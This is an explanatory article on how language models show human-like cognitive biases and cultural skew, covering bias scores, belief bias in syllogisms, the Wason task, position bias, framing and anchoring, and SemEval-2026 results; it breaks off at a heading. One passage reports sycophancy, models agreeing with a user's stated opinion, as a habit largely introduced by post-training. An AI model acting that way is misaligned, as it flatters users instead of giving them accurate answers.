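# Human Cognitive Biases and Cultural Skew in Language Models

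## What it means for a language model to share a human bias

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. This process lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested these models with the puzzles and questionnaires they use on people. The models make some of the reasoning errors that people make, and their answers to opinion surveys are closer to those of some populations than others. "Bias" is the usual word for both patterns, but they need different definitions and different tests.

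### How developers make a language model

A bias could enter a language model at any of several stages of training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next word in a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. The resulting base model continues a passage in the same style, and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

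Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers to instructions. Preference optimization shifts the model towards the kinds of answers that people or other models rated higher. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely, for instance correct solutions to a mathematics problem. Many current models also learn to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

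Human judgement thus enters a model through the training text, the example answers and the ratings. For this reason, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) thought it likely that human biases "creep into" models during training. Their paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, presents a benchmark of 30 biases. This claim of inheritance is about causes, so a human-like error in a finished model does not establish it.

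### Cognitive bias and its neighbours

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of logic, probability or consistency. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias more narrowly as a systematic and reproducible deviation from a correct answer that one can compute. This definition works for a syllogism or a probability problem, but less well for a budget decision, since no share of a budget is the correct one. The standard for a budget decision is consistency. A manager who would otherwise allocate 40% should not allocate 60% just because somebody mentioned a high number. Psychologists call this pull towards an arbitrary number anchoring.

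Bias is systematic, unlike random error, which largely cancels out over many answers. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people's errors were systematic. They gave 70 participants everyday cause-and-effect questions and later repeated the ones each person had missed. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, so inattention and guessing could not explain most of the errors.

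Prejudice is judging people by the group they belong to. It is unfair or gets the facts about an individual wrong, but a prejudiced argument can still be valid in form. Sycophancy is agreement with the user, triggered by the user's opinion rather than by a feature of the problem. It may also have a different origin. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most base models rarely follow such cues and that post-training largely introduces the habit. Researchers classify these tendencies differently. Huang and colleagues count stereotyping as a cognitive bias, along with habits they attribute to training, such as picking whichever option comes first. A single figure for a model's "cognitive bias" can therefore combine quite different things.

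### The bias score

The usual measurement compares answers to two prompts that differ in one element. In the anchoring test of Malberg and colleagues, both prompts describe a manager who must set, say, an advertising budget on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. The neutral prompt simply asks for the level. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, or some other arbitrary figure. Let a₁ be the answer to the neutral prompt and a₂ the answer to the prompt with the anchor. Let y₁ and y₂ be reference points on the scale, and let k be +1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean the human direction. The bias score is then

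score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Division by the larger of the two distances keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anchor is 80%, that it is the reference point for both answers, and that k is 1. A model answers 40% to the neutral prompt and 60% to the prompt with the anchor. Its distance from the anchor falls from 40 points to 20, so its score is (40 − 20)/40 = 0.5. If it had answered 20% to the prompt with the anchor, its distance would have grown to 60 points and its score would be (40 − 60)/60, or about −0.33, which is anchoring in reverse.

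The choice of normalization changes the figures a good deal, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same formula. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, divides the average shift by the length of the scale, which gives (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2 for the same invented answers. A model that moved from 70% to 80% would score 1 on the first formula and 0.1 on the second. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes another version for questions where a biased person would favour one particular answer. It subtracts that answer's share without the biasing element from its share with it.

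The sign of a bias score also matters, because without it random choices can look like a strong bias. As a check, Malberg and colleagues scored a program that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as they should, but their absolute values averaged 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 language models in the study.

### Cultural skew and WEIRD populations

A model has a cultural skew when its answers are closer to those of some populations than to those of others. The definition relies on comparison because logic does not determine a correct answer to questions such as how important religion should be in a person's life. One widely used source of human answers is the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values and attitudes with national samples from dozens of countries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of respondents in country A and 30% in country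 B agree with a statement, and that a model agrees in 65 of 100 runs. The model is 5 points from A and 35 from B, so it skews towards A on this item. This skew is not an error, and a model that matched B would also be skewed.

Much of this research uses the term WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) applied it to the societies that supply most of psychology's participants. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Their own review found that people from these societies were often outliers, even in their susceptibility to some visual illusions.

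Henrich and colleagues reviewed findings on perception, reasoning and similar topics that psychologists had assumed to hold for everyone. They left out personal values because researchers already expect those to vary between societies. Their criticism therefore applies to cognitive bias as well as cultural skew. When a model seems to reason "like people", the people it is compared with are often WEIRD. Baumard and Sperber (2010) cautioned in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that groups who play an economic game differently may have interpreted the situation differently, with no deep psychological difference between them. Likewise, a model whose answer changes when a researcher rewords the question may simply have interpreted the new wording differently.

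### Five grades of resemblance

The claim that a model shares a human bias can be weak or very strong, so it helps to distinguish five grades: the model's bias has the same direction as the human one, has the same size, appears with difficulty on the same items, responds the same way to changed conditions, and has the same internal cause. Each grade also requires all the earlier ones. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, draws a related distinction between giving the same answers as people, making errors on the same items, and reproducing the signature effects of human perception.

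*Same direction* requires only that a model's bias score have the same sign as the human score, and models do not always meet even this requirement. In Kraishan's test of seven models, an anchor pulled every model's answers towards itself, as it does with people. But the framing effect, a change of choice when the same options are worded differently, ran opposite to the human pattern in all seven. Each result is based on five test items.

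Showing that a bias is the *same size* in people and models requires both to answer the same items on the same scale. Kraishan's study had no human participants, so its average anchoring score of 0.163 shows the direction of the models' bias but not whether they are more or less prone to anchoring than people are.

*Same items found hard* is a stricter standard than equal error rates, because two test-takers with equal error rates can get different questions wrong. One measure is error consistency, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) traces to comparisons between image classifiers and people. It is the difference between the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong and the share expected by chance, divided by the largest that difference could be. If two test-takers are each right 80% of the time, the share expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8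 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the observed share were 0.84 (an invented figure), their error consistency would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for this kind of match, using correlations, in 142 people and 46 models. Both groups did well when the right completion was that soup on a stove gets warmer after somebody turns the stove on. Both did much worse when the soup was on the table and the right completion was that it gets colder. For gemma-4-12b, a small open model, performance across question types correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. The larger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% of the questions right, against 71% for people, but followed the human pattern less closely, so a model can evidently become less like people as it becomes more accurate.

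*Same response to changed conditions* means that a model's bias grows and shrinks under the same conditions as the human one. A common theory attributes anchoring to fast, intuitive judgement, which deliberation can correct. Kraishan let models reason for longer before they answered, and the size of the bias did not reliably fall in any of them. The test had a narrow range, since GPT-5.1 used nearly the same amount of reasoning at every non-zero setting. It also compared the models with a theory about people, not with people tested under the same conditions.

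*Same internal cause* is the hardest to show because it requires observing the process in both models and people. Researchers can observe it inside a model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before factual questions, once with a number and once with a string of Xs, and traced which internal connections carried the difference. These connections were mostly in the middle and later layers of the two Qwen models, but earlier in the two Llama models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found the anchor's influence only before the middle layers. If two families of language model can produce the same bias through partly different internal processes, researchers can't assume that models and people share a process.

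Studdiford and Lupyan concede that they cannot probe human mental representations directly. *Great Models Think Alike* reports an argument that would avoid this problem by inferring mechanisms from mistakes, since similar mechanisms make similar mistakes. But different mechanisms can make similar mistakes too, so shared errors are evidence of a shared cause but not proof. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses critics who make the same point about language, objecting that a match in behaviour does not justify conclusions about the procedure behind it.

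### A hard case: lost in the middle

People who study a list of words recall the beginning and the end better than the middle. Language models show a similar effect, known as "lost in the middle", in which they use a fact from a long text more accurately when it appears near the beginning or the end. A fact's position has no bearing on whether it is true, so the models are inconsistent, and they favor the same positions people do.

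The size of the effect now depends on the model and the task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the relevant document among 20 in English. Accuracy varied with the document's position by 6.8 points for the smallest model they tested and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found far larger drops in accuracy when mathematics problems were in the middle of a long context. At the shorter context length, about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), Kimi k2.5 solved only 40% of the problems in the middle. Repeating the problem at the end of a context of that length brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy on problems that appeared only at the end.

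The internal cause looks unlike anything psychologists propose for human memory. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the curve for a network with random weights, before any training. In the usual design each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. An untrained layer in effect averages over them, and the early words enter more and more of these averages as layers accumulate. After H layers, the influence of a word at relative position x on the final position is

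ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With three layers this gives about 10.6 for a word 1% of the way into the text and 0.24 for a word halfway through. The last word gets its advantage from connections that bypass the averaging and carry its signal straight to the output. Measurements on an untrained 24-layer network followed the predicted shape almost exactly, and the dip in the middle was deeper after training. Because the untrained network had read no human text, its bias toward the first and last words cannot come from human data.

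In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) give a competing explanation. They trained small models from random weights on two memory tasks from psychology, recalling a whole list and recalling its last few items. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks together developed the U-shaped curve. The researchers interpret it as an adaptation to the tasks' demands, and some psychologists explain the human curve similarly. In a simplified setting, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found the curve only when the training data favoured both ends.

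These findings are compatible with Chowdhury's, which concern a word's influence on the output, not the accuracy of recall. The architecture may create a bias that the training task then strengthens or offsets. Whether the case fails the last grade depends on how specifically we describe the cause. Models and people could share an adaptation to memory demands in a system that takes items in order. But repeated averaging across layers, with a bypass for the final word, is specific to one kind of network, so under that description models and people resemble each other only in behaviour.

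## Content effects in logical reasoning

An argument's validity depends on its form, not its subject. Yet people reason more accurately when a problem's content fits their beliefs about the world. Psychologists call this a content effect. Content effects are useful for comparing people with language models because each problem has a logically correct answer, so researchers can count the errors of both.

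### Validity and believability

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two categories with a word such as "all", "some" or "no". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give an example much like this one:

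> All students read. Some of those who read write essays. So some students write essays.

The conclusion is true, and people often call the argument valid. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with different content:

> All students read. Some of those who read are professors. So some students are professors.

Neither argument is valid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students, and so might the readers who are professors. Anyone who accepts the first argument but rejects the second is responding to how believable the conclusion is. This is belief bias, the form the content effect takes with syllogisms.

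Belief can also lead people to reject a valid argument. "All birds are fish. All sparrows are birds. So all sparrows are fish" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. A person who rejects it because sparrows are not fish is judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three experiments on this conflict and found substantial effects of both logic and belief. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a short popular account, gives these rates at which participants accepted the conclusion:

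| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Participants accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often when the conclusion was believable, and invalid arguments 84 points more often. Validity made no difference to acceptance when the conclusion was believable, but when it was unbelievable, participants accepted valid arguments 38 points more often than invalid ones. Evans and colleagues found in all their experiments that belief had a larger effect on invalid arguments, so checking a model for this asymmetry is a finer test than measuring the average effect of belief.

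Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. According to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, most current theories belong to a dual-process framework, in which fast judgements based on belief compete with slower analysis.

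### The Wason card task

Peter Wason's 1968 selection task shows a content effect with a different kind of problem. In the version Lampinen and colleagues describe, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The correct choice is D and 7. Only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule, and either of these cards could do so. The 3 is irrelevant, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Most of Wason's participants chose the D, but many more chose the 3 than the 7. Psychologists use the term "matching bias" for choosing the two cards that the rule mentions. Training in mathematics helps only somewhat. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of the mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians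 solved an abstract version.

In another version of the task, the cards represent people in a bar. The rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the D and the 7.

This contrast is less clean than the one between the two syllogisms, because participants in the bar version look for people who break a rule, while participants in the letter version test whether a statement is true. One well-known explanation relies on this difference and attributes the improvement to mental mechanisms for social reasoning that evolved in humans. If a language model also did better with the drinking rule, that would suggest a more general explanation is possible.

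### Models and people on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues compared models with people on both tasks and on a simpler one. The first version of their preprint, from 2022, tested only models. They then revised the problems so that people and models could answer them in nearly the same form, added human participants in 2023, and published the study in a journal in 2024. They wrote new problems because the classic ones appear in articles and course materials that may have been in the models' training data.

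The final study covered five models. Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2 were base models, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, without asking for written reasoning. For most tasks, they first corrected for how likely each answer was without the question. The 985 human participants were native English speakers in the UK, and each answered one question from each task.

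In the simplest task, people and models completed a comparison. For example, the logical way to complete "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are" is "bigger than seas", which is false in the real world. People and models both did well, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on the accuracy of either.

The syllogisms were harder. The researchers wrote 12 sets of four arguments about the same categories. Each set had one valid and one invalid argument for a believable conclusion, and one of each for an unbelievable conclusion. Content had a significant effect on people and on all five models. The models' main error, like people's, was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. In people and in three of the models (the larger PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5), validity affected judgments more when the conclusion was unbelievable, much as it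 had in 1983. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show this difference.

In the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. People did not do significantly better than that overall, even though some could earn a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones such as "if the cards have a plural word, then they have a positive emotion". All five models did better with realistic rules, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of them. The models were generally more accurate than people and had larger content effects, whereas the effects for syllogisms were similar in size.

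#### Nonsense words

A third version of each problem replaced the familiar nouns with invented ones, as in "kleegs are smaller than feps". Nobody has beliefs about kleegs, so these problems show how people and models reason when content can neither help nor mislead them. On nonsense syllogisms, people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid" but still responded somewhat to the logic. However, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla called nearly every nonsense argument valid, while the PaLM models distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well.

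Nonsense rules in the card task needed a different format, such as "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", because otherwise nobody could tell which cards matched the rule. The PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well with these rules as with realistic ones. This is hard to reconcile with the simple account that models need familiar content, but the different format may have made the problem easier.

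#### Individual items and errors

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether models did worse on the items that people found hard, after controlling for experimental condition. They found a significant relationship for both the comparisons and the syllogisms. Their statistics convert to correlations of roughly 0.12 for the comparisons and 0.26 for the syllogisms, so the relationship is weak. Each person saw only one syllogism, so human accuracy on each one is based on few answers, and this noise would lower the correlation.

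The researchers measured a model's confidence as the gap in log-probability between its first and second choices. On the comparisons and the syllogisms, models were also more confident about the problems that people answered faster, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy and content. The researchers found no such relationship on the card task.

Models' errors were less like people's in the card task. Models made the matching error less often than people, and they more often chose a card on which the first half of the rule was false, like the F in Wason's version. When the scoring did not correct for each answer's baseline probability, the models' errors were in some cases closer to human ones.

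In the study, models from 2022 and 2023 showed content effects in the same direction as humans. On syllogisms, the effects were also similar in size, although the match on individual items was weak. Larger models were more accurate but did not necessarily have smaller content effects, and training on instructions made no consistent difference.

In *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that larger models in the PaLM 2 family were more logical than both smaller ones and people. Even the largest made systematic errors. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) point out in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* that one of these was a sensitivity to the order of the terms, which is a matter of an argument's structure, not its content. A model can therefore be more accurate than people overall and still have some human-like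 biases.

### Measuring the effect in newer models

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured belief bias in ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Its 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premise types and used categories from ten nested triples, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were plausible, meaning true in the real world, and half were implausible. The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid".

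Let A be a model's accuracy on one of the four kinds of argument. The content effect is then

content effect = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

The first difference is how much a true conclusion raises accuracy on valid arguments, and the second is how much a false conclusion raises accuracy on invalid ones. With accuracies expressed as fractions, the result is 1 if plausibility alone decides the answer and 0 if it has no overall effect. A negative value means a bias in the opposite direction.

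When Qwen2.5-32B answered without written reasoning, it correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 60.9% of those with implausible ones, a difference of 39.1 points. It correctly judged 98.0% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 67.5% of those with plausible ones, a difference of 30.5 points. The mean of the two differences is 34.8 points, or a content effect of 0.348.

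The same formula gives 0.65 for the human acceptance rates from the 1983 experiments. Those participants saw different arguments, so the two numbers do not show that people are more biased than Qwen2.5-32B. The separate differences are more informative. The table below gives them for people and five of the models, calculated from the accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues report.

| | Difference on valid arguments | Difference on invalid arguments | Content effect, direct answer | Content effect, chain of thought |
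|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1983) | 46 points | 84 points | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 12.3 | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.1 | 30.5 | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.4 | 6.2 | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.0 | 12.5 | 0.182 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Belief affected people's judgments more on invalid arguments than on valid ones. Nine of the ten models showed the reverse, and in Qwen3-32B the two effects were equal. People mostly accepted invalid arguments because they believed the conclusion, whereas these models more often rejected valid arguments because the conclusion was false. A general tendency to answer "invalid" might explain part of this difference. Like people, the newer models favor arguments with believable conclusions, but they do not show the larger effect on invalid arguments that three of the five older models in Lampinen and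 colleagues' study did.

Chain of thought reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models and left Qwen3-32B's small effect unchanged. Accuracy rose to between 89% and 98%, and the asymmetry between valid and invalid arguments no longer had a consistent direction. Dual-process theories would predict the smaller content effect if written reasoning works like human deliberation. Anchoring is different, because longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it in Kraishan's test. People who took longer over the card task were also more accurate, but this is only a loose parallel. They chose how long to take, and more careful people may have been slower, whereas the models were made to reason in writing.

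### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes from its input. They recorded the activations just before a model gave its answer. For each layer, they averaged the activations for the arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, leading from "invalid" to "valid". They obtained a direction for plausibility from a separate task, in which the models judged whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

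To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, the researchers steered the model by adding the directions to a layer's activations or subtracting them, whichever pushed against the answer it would otherwise have given. Steering reversed nearly every answer when applied in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, and almost none in the early layers.

The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. Both tasks involve a choice between two answers and share much of their vocabulary, so some of the similarity might come from the format or the vocabulary. To test this, the researchers derived directions for two control tasks. In one, the model chose the broader of two categories taken from the same ten triples. In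 the other, it judged whether a request was harmful. The cosine similarity of these directions to the validity direction was only between −0.17 and 0.13, so neither the format nor the vocabulary explains the overlap.

The researchers then used the direction for each judgement to steer the other. Adding the plausibility direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity direction could change whether it judged a statement true. In nine of the ten models, this cross-steering reversed more than three quarters of the answers at the most effective layer. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it reversed about half. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the answers.

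Models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. However, chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity. Overlapping directions therefore cannot fully explain the effect, and chain of thought must reduce it in some other way.

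The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. They had searched for the layer and multiplier that worked best, so the intervention may work less well on new problems.

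These findings do not show that content effects have the same cause in people and models. Bertolazzi and colleagues regard dual-process theory as the best explanation of the human effect and cite brain-imaging studies in its support, but their results concern a single network in which two judgements use similar directions. Lampinen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for psychology, arguing that one system can produce both biased and careful answers, so this behaviour alone does not require two systems. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap in directions comes from training text in which valid arguments usually have true premises, but they did not test this.

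### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made the content effect the subject of a task in 2026. Teams had to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid regardless of their plausibility. The first of four subtasks was in English, and others added irrelevant premises or extended the test to 12 languages. The ranking used a combined score, which Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give as

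score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B partly on problems in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. Their system had an accuracy of 96.34% and a content effect of 2.15 percentage points. The score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), which is about 96.34/2.1474, or 44.86. A perfect system would score 100.

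A score below 50 for a system that is right 96% of the time looks odd, and the reason lies in how the competition measured the content effect. It averaged four absolute differences in accuracy: two between plausible and implausible arguments, and two between valid and invalid ones. As with unsigned bias scores, even random errors then produce a positive content effect. Kartáč and colleagues calculated how large it would be on average for an unbiased system that is right with probability a on each of four groups of N arguments:

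expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The English test set had 191 syllogisms, or about 48 in each group. For a system with an accuracy of 96.34%, the formula gives about 3.1, so a measured effect of 2.15 is not evidence of bias. In the English subtask, only four submissions had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased system. The score is also very sensitive to errors near the top. Li and colleagues tested an unnamed commercial model that made one error on the 191 problems, which lowered its score from 100 to 57.68.

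The competition's measure can also show a large content effect when belief has almost no effect on accuracy. Akinfaderin and Diallo had a language model extract the logical structure of each argument and a solver decide whether it was valid. On the competition's training data, this system correctly judged about 98% of invalid arguments but only about 52% of valid ones, because extraction mistakes usually made valid arguments invalid. Its content effect on the competition's measure was 26.28. Yet plausibility changed its accuracy by less than four percentage points for both valid and invalid arguments, and the formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues gives about −0.02. The two measures agree for a model like Qwen2.5-32B, whose errors mostly follow belief.

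#### What symbolic parsing achieved

The most successful systems made the logical judgement outside the language model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, converted each argument into a standard form and looked it up in a table. Each of the three statements in a syllogism has one of four types ("all are", "none are", "some are" and "some are not"), and the category that the premises share can be positioned in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms. Traditional logic counts 24 of these as valid. The system scored a perfect 100 on the English subtask.

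Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 with this approach. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the arguments in standard form and a fixed program to check them. They ranked ninth, and the first nine entries all had perfect scores.

Kartáč and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, on their validation problems. When it judged validity directly, its accuracy was 84.2% and its content effect was 14.67. When it only translated each sentence into a logical formula and a theorem prover checked validity, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.28. When the model judged the formulas itself, accuracy was 79.2% and the content effect was 20.21, both worse than when it judged the original sentences. The formulas still named the categories with ordinary words, so they still gave the model information about the argument's subject.

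These results are useful for engineering but provide little evidence about whether a language model can reason without regard to content, because the table or the prover decides what follows. They do show that even a small model could usually identify the form of an argument, and that belief interfered mainly when the model had to judge what followed.

#### A more recent model on its own

Muhamad and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the English arguments without a parser. It was 98.43% accurate and had a content effect of 2.13, about what Kartáč and colleagues' formula predicts for an unbiased system. At this level of accuracy, the English test cannot show even whether any bias in the model runs in the same direction as the human bias.

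The individual errors do not settle the matter either. Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of them to plausibility. Their main example is an argument from "no bikes are cars" and "every bike is a vehicle" to "some vehicles are bikes", which Gemini called valid but the answer key marks as invalid. However, the competition followed Aristotle in assuming that every category has members, and if there are bikes and all of them are vehicles, then some vehicles are bikes. Gemini's answer was therefore arguably correct. Kartáč and colleagues found an argument of the same form, about birds and fish, and classed it as logically valid even though it lacks the structure of a proper syllogism.

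On a harder version of the task, with irrelevant premises and 12 languages, Gemini's accuracy fell to 87% and its content effect rose to 7.29. An unbiased system with that accuracy would average a content effect of about 5.5 on a test of this size, so the evidence for belief bias remains weak. Some of Gemini's mistakes in other languages had a different cause. In one Spanish argument, it misread a phrase meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" as "no key is an object", and so rejected a valid conclusion.

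## Framing, anchoring and other biases in decisions

Most decisions lack the single correct answer that a syllogism has, so tests for bias in decisions look for inconsistency instead.

### The disease problem

The best-known test of this kind comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 paper *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group chose between programmes A and B, and another between C and D.

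| Programme | Description | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will | 78% |

If 400 of the 600 people die, 200 survive, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same, since each gives a one-third chance that everyone lives. The gamble saves 600 × 1/3 = 200 people on average, so the expected number of survivors does not favour either option. A person may reasonably prefer certainty or the gamble, but should have the same preference in both versions. Instead, the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% for A to 22% for C.

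Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost makes less difference than the one before. Suppose that gaining or losing x lives feels like √x. In the first version, the reference point is that everyone dies, so saving 200 people for certain feels like a gain of √200, or about 14.1. The gamble feels like 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option seems better. In the second version, the reference point is that nobody dies, so the certain option feels like a loss of √400, or 20. The gamble feels like a loss of 2/3 × √600, or about 16.3, so it seems less bad.

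The problem is famous, so it probably appears many times in language models' training data, along with its explanation. Newer studies of framing in models therefore mostly use new scenarios.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman's classic anchoring experiment, described in 1974, used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The medians differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point distance between the anchors.

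In the original anchoring experiment, participants watched a wheel pick the number, apparently by chance, so they had no reason to treat it as a hint. Tests for language models usually leave out the wheel. For example, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses factual questions with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value were 300, the anchors would be 450 and 200. Both are fairly close to the truth, so a respondent who had no idea of the answer would do well to treat them as hints. When a model's estimate moves towards an unexplained number in a prompt, the movement resembles human anchoring but is less clearly a mistake.

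### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) tested an early large language model on standard psychology experiments. GPT-3 answered many of the short written problems as well as people or better, though according to Kraishan's summary, the study also found several human-like errors. Small changes to a problem could make the model's answers much worse. Its successes and errors are therefore hard to interpret, since it may have been repeating text about the original versions.

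In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski published a study of intuitive errors in *Nature Computational Science*. They used questions with a tempting wrong answer, similar to the bat-and-ball problem. In that problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. As OpenAI's models grew, they more often gave the kind of wrong answer that people give. ChatGPT, which came later, mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning.

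Another team found a similar sequence with new versions of these questions and of the "Linda problem", in which people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The team's summary, *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, reports that the oldest models gave no sensible answers, intermediate versions of GPT-3 made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperformed people. Asking an intermediate model to think step by step, or showing it one solved example, improved its answers.

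Even the intermediate models resembled people only to a limited extent. Few of them came close to the human rates of correct and intuitive answers, and the questions that people found hardest were not necessarily the hardest for models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also performed differently when the team retested them a few months later. A finding that language models share a human error may therefore apply only to some models and only for a limited time.

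### Many biases at once

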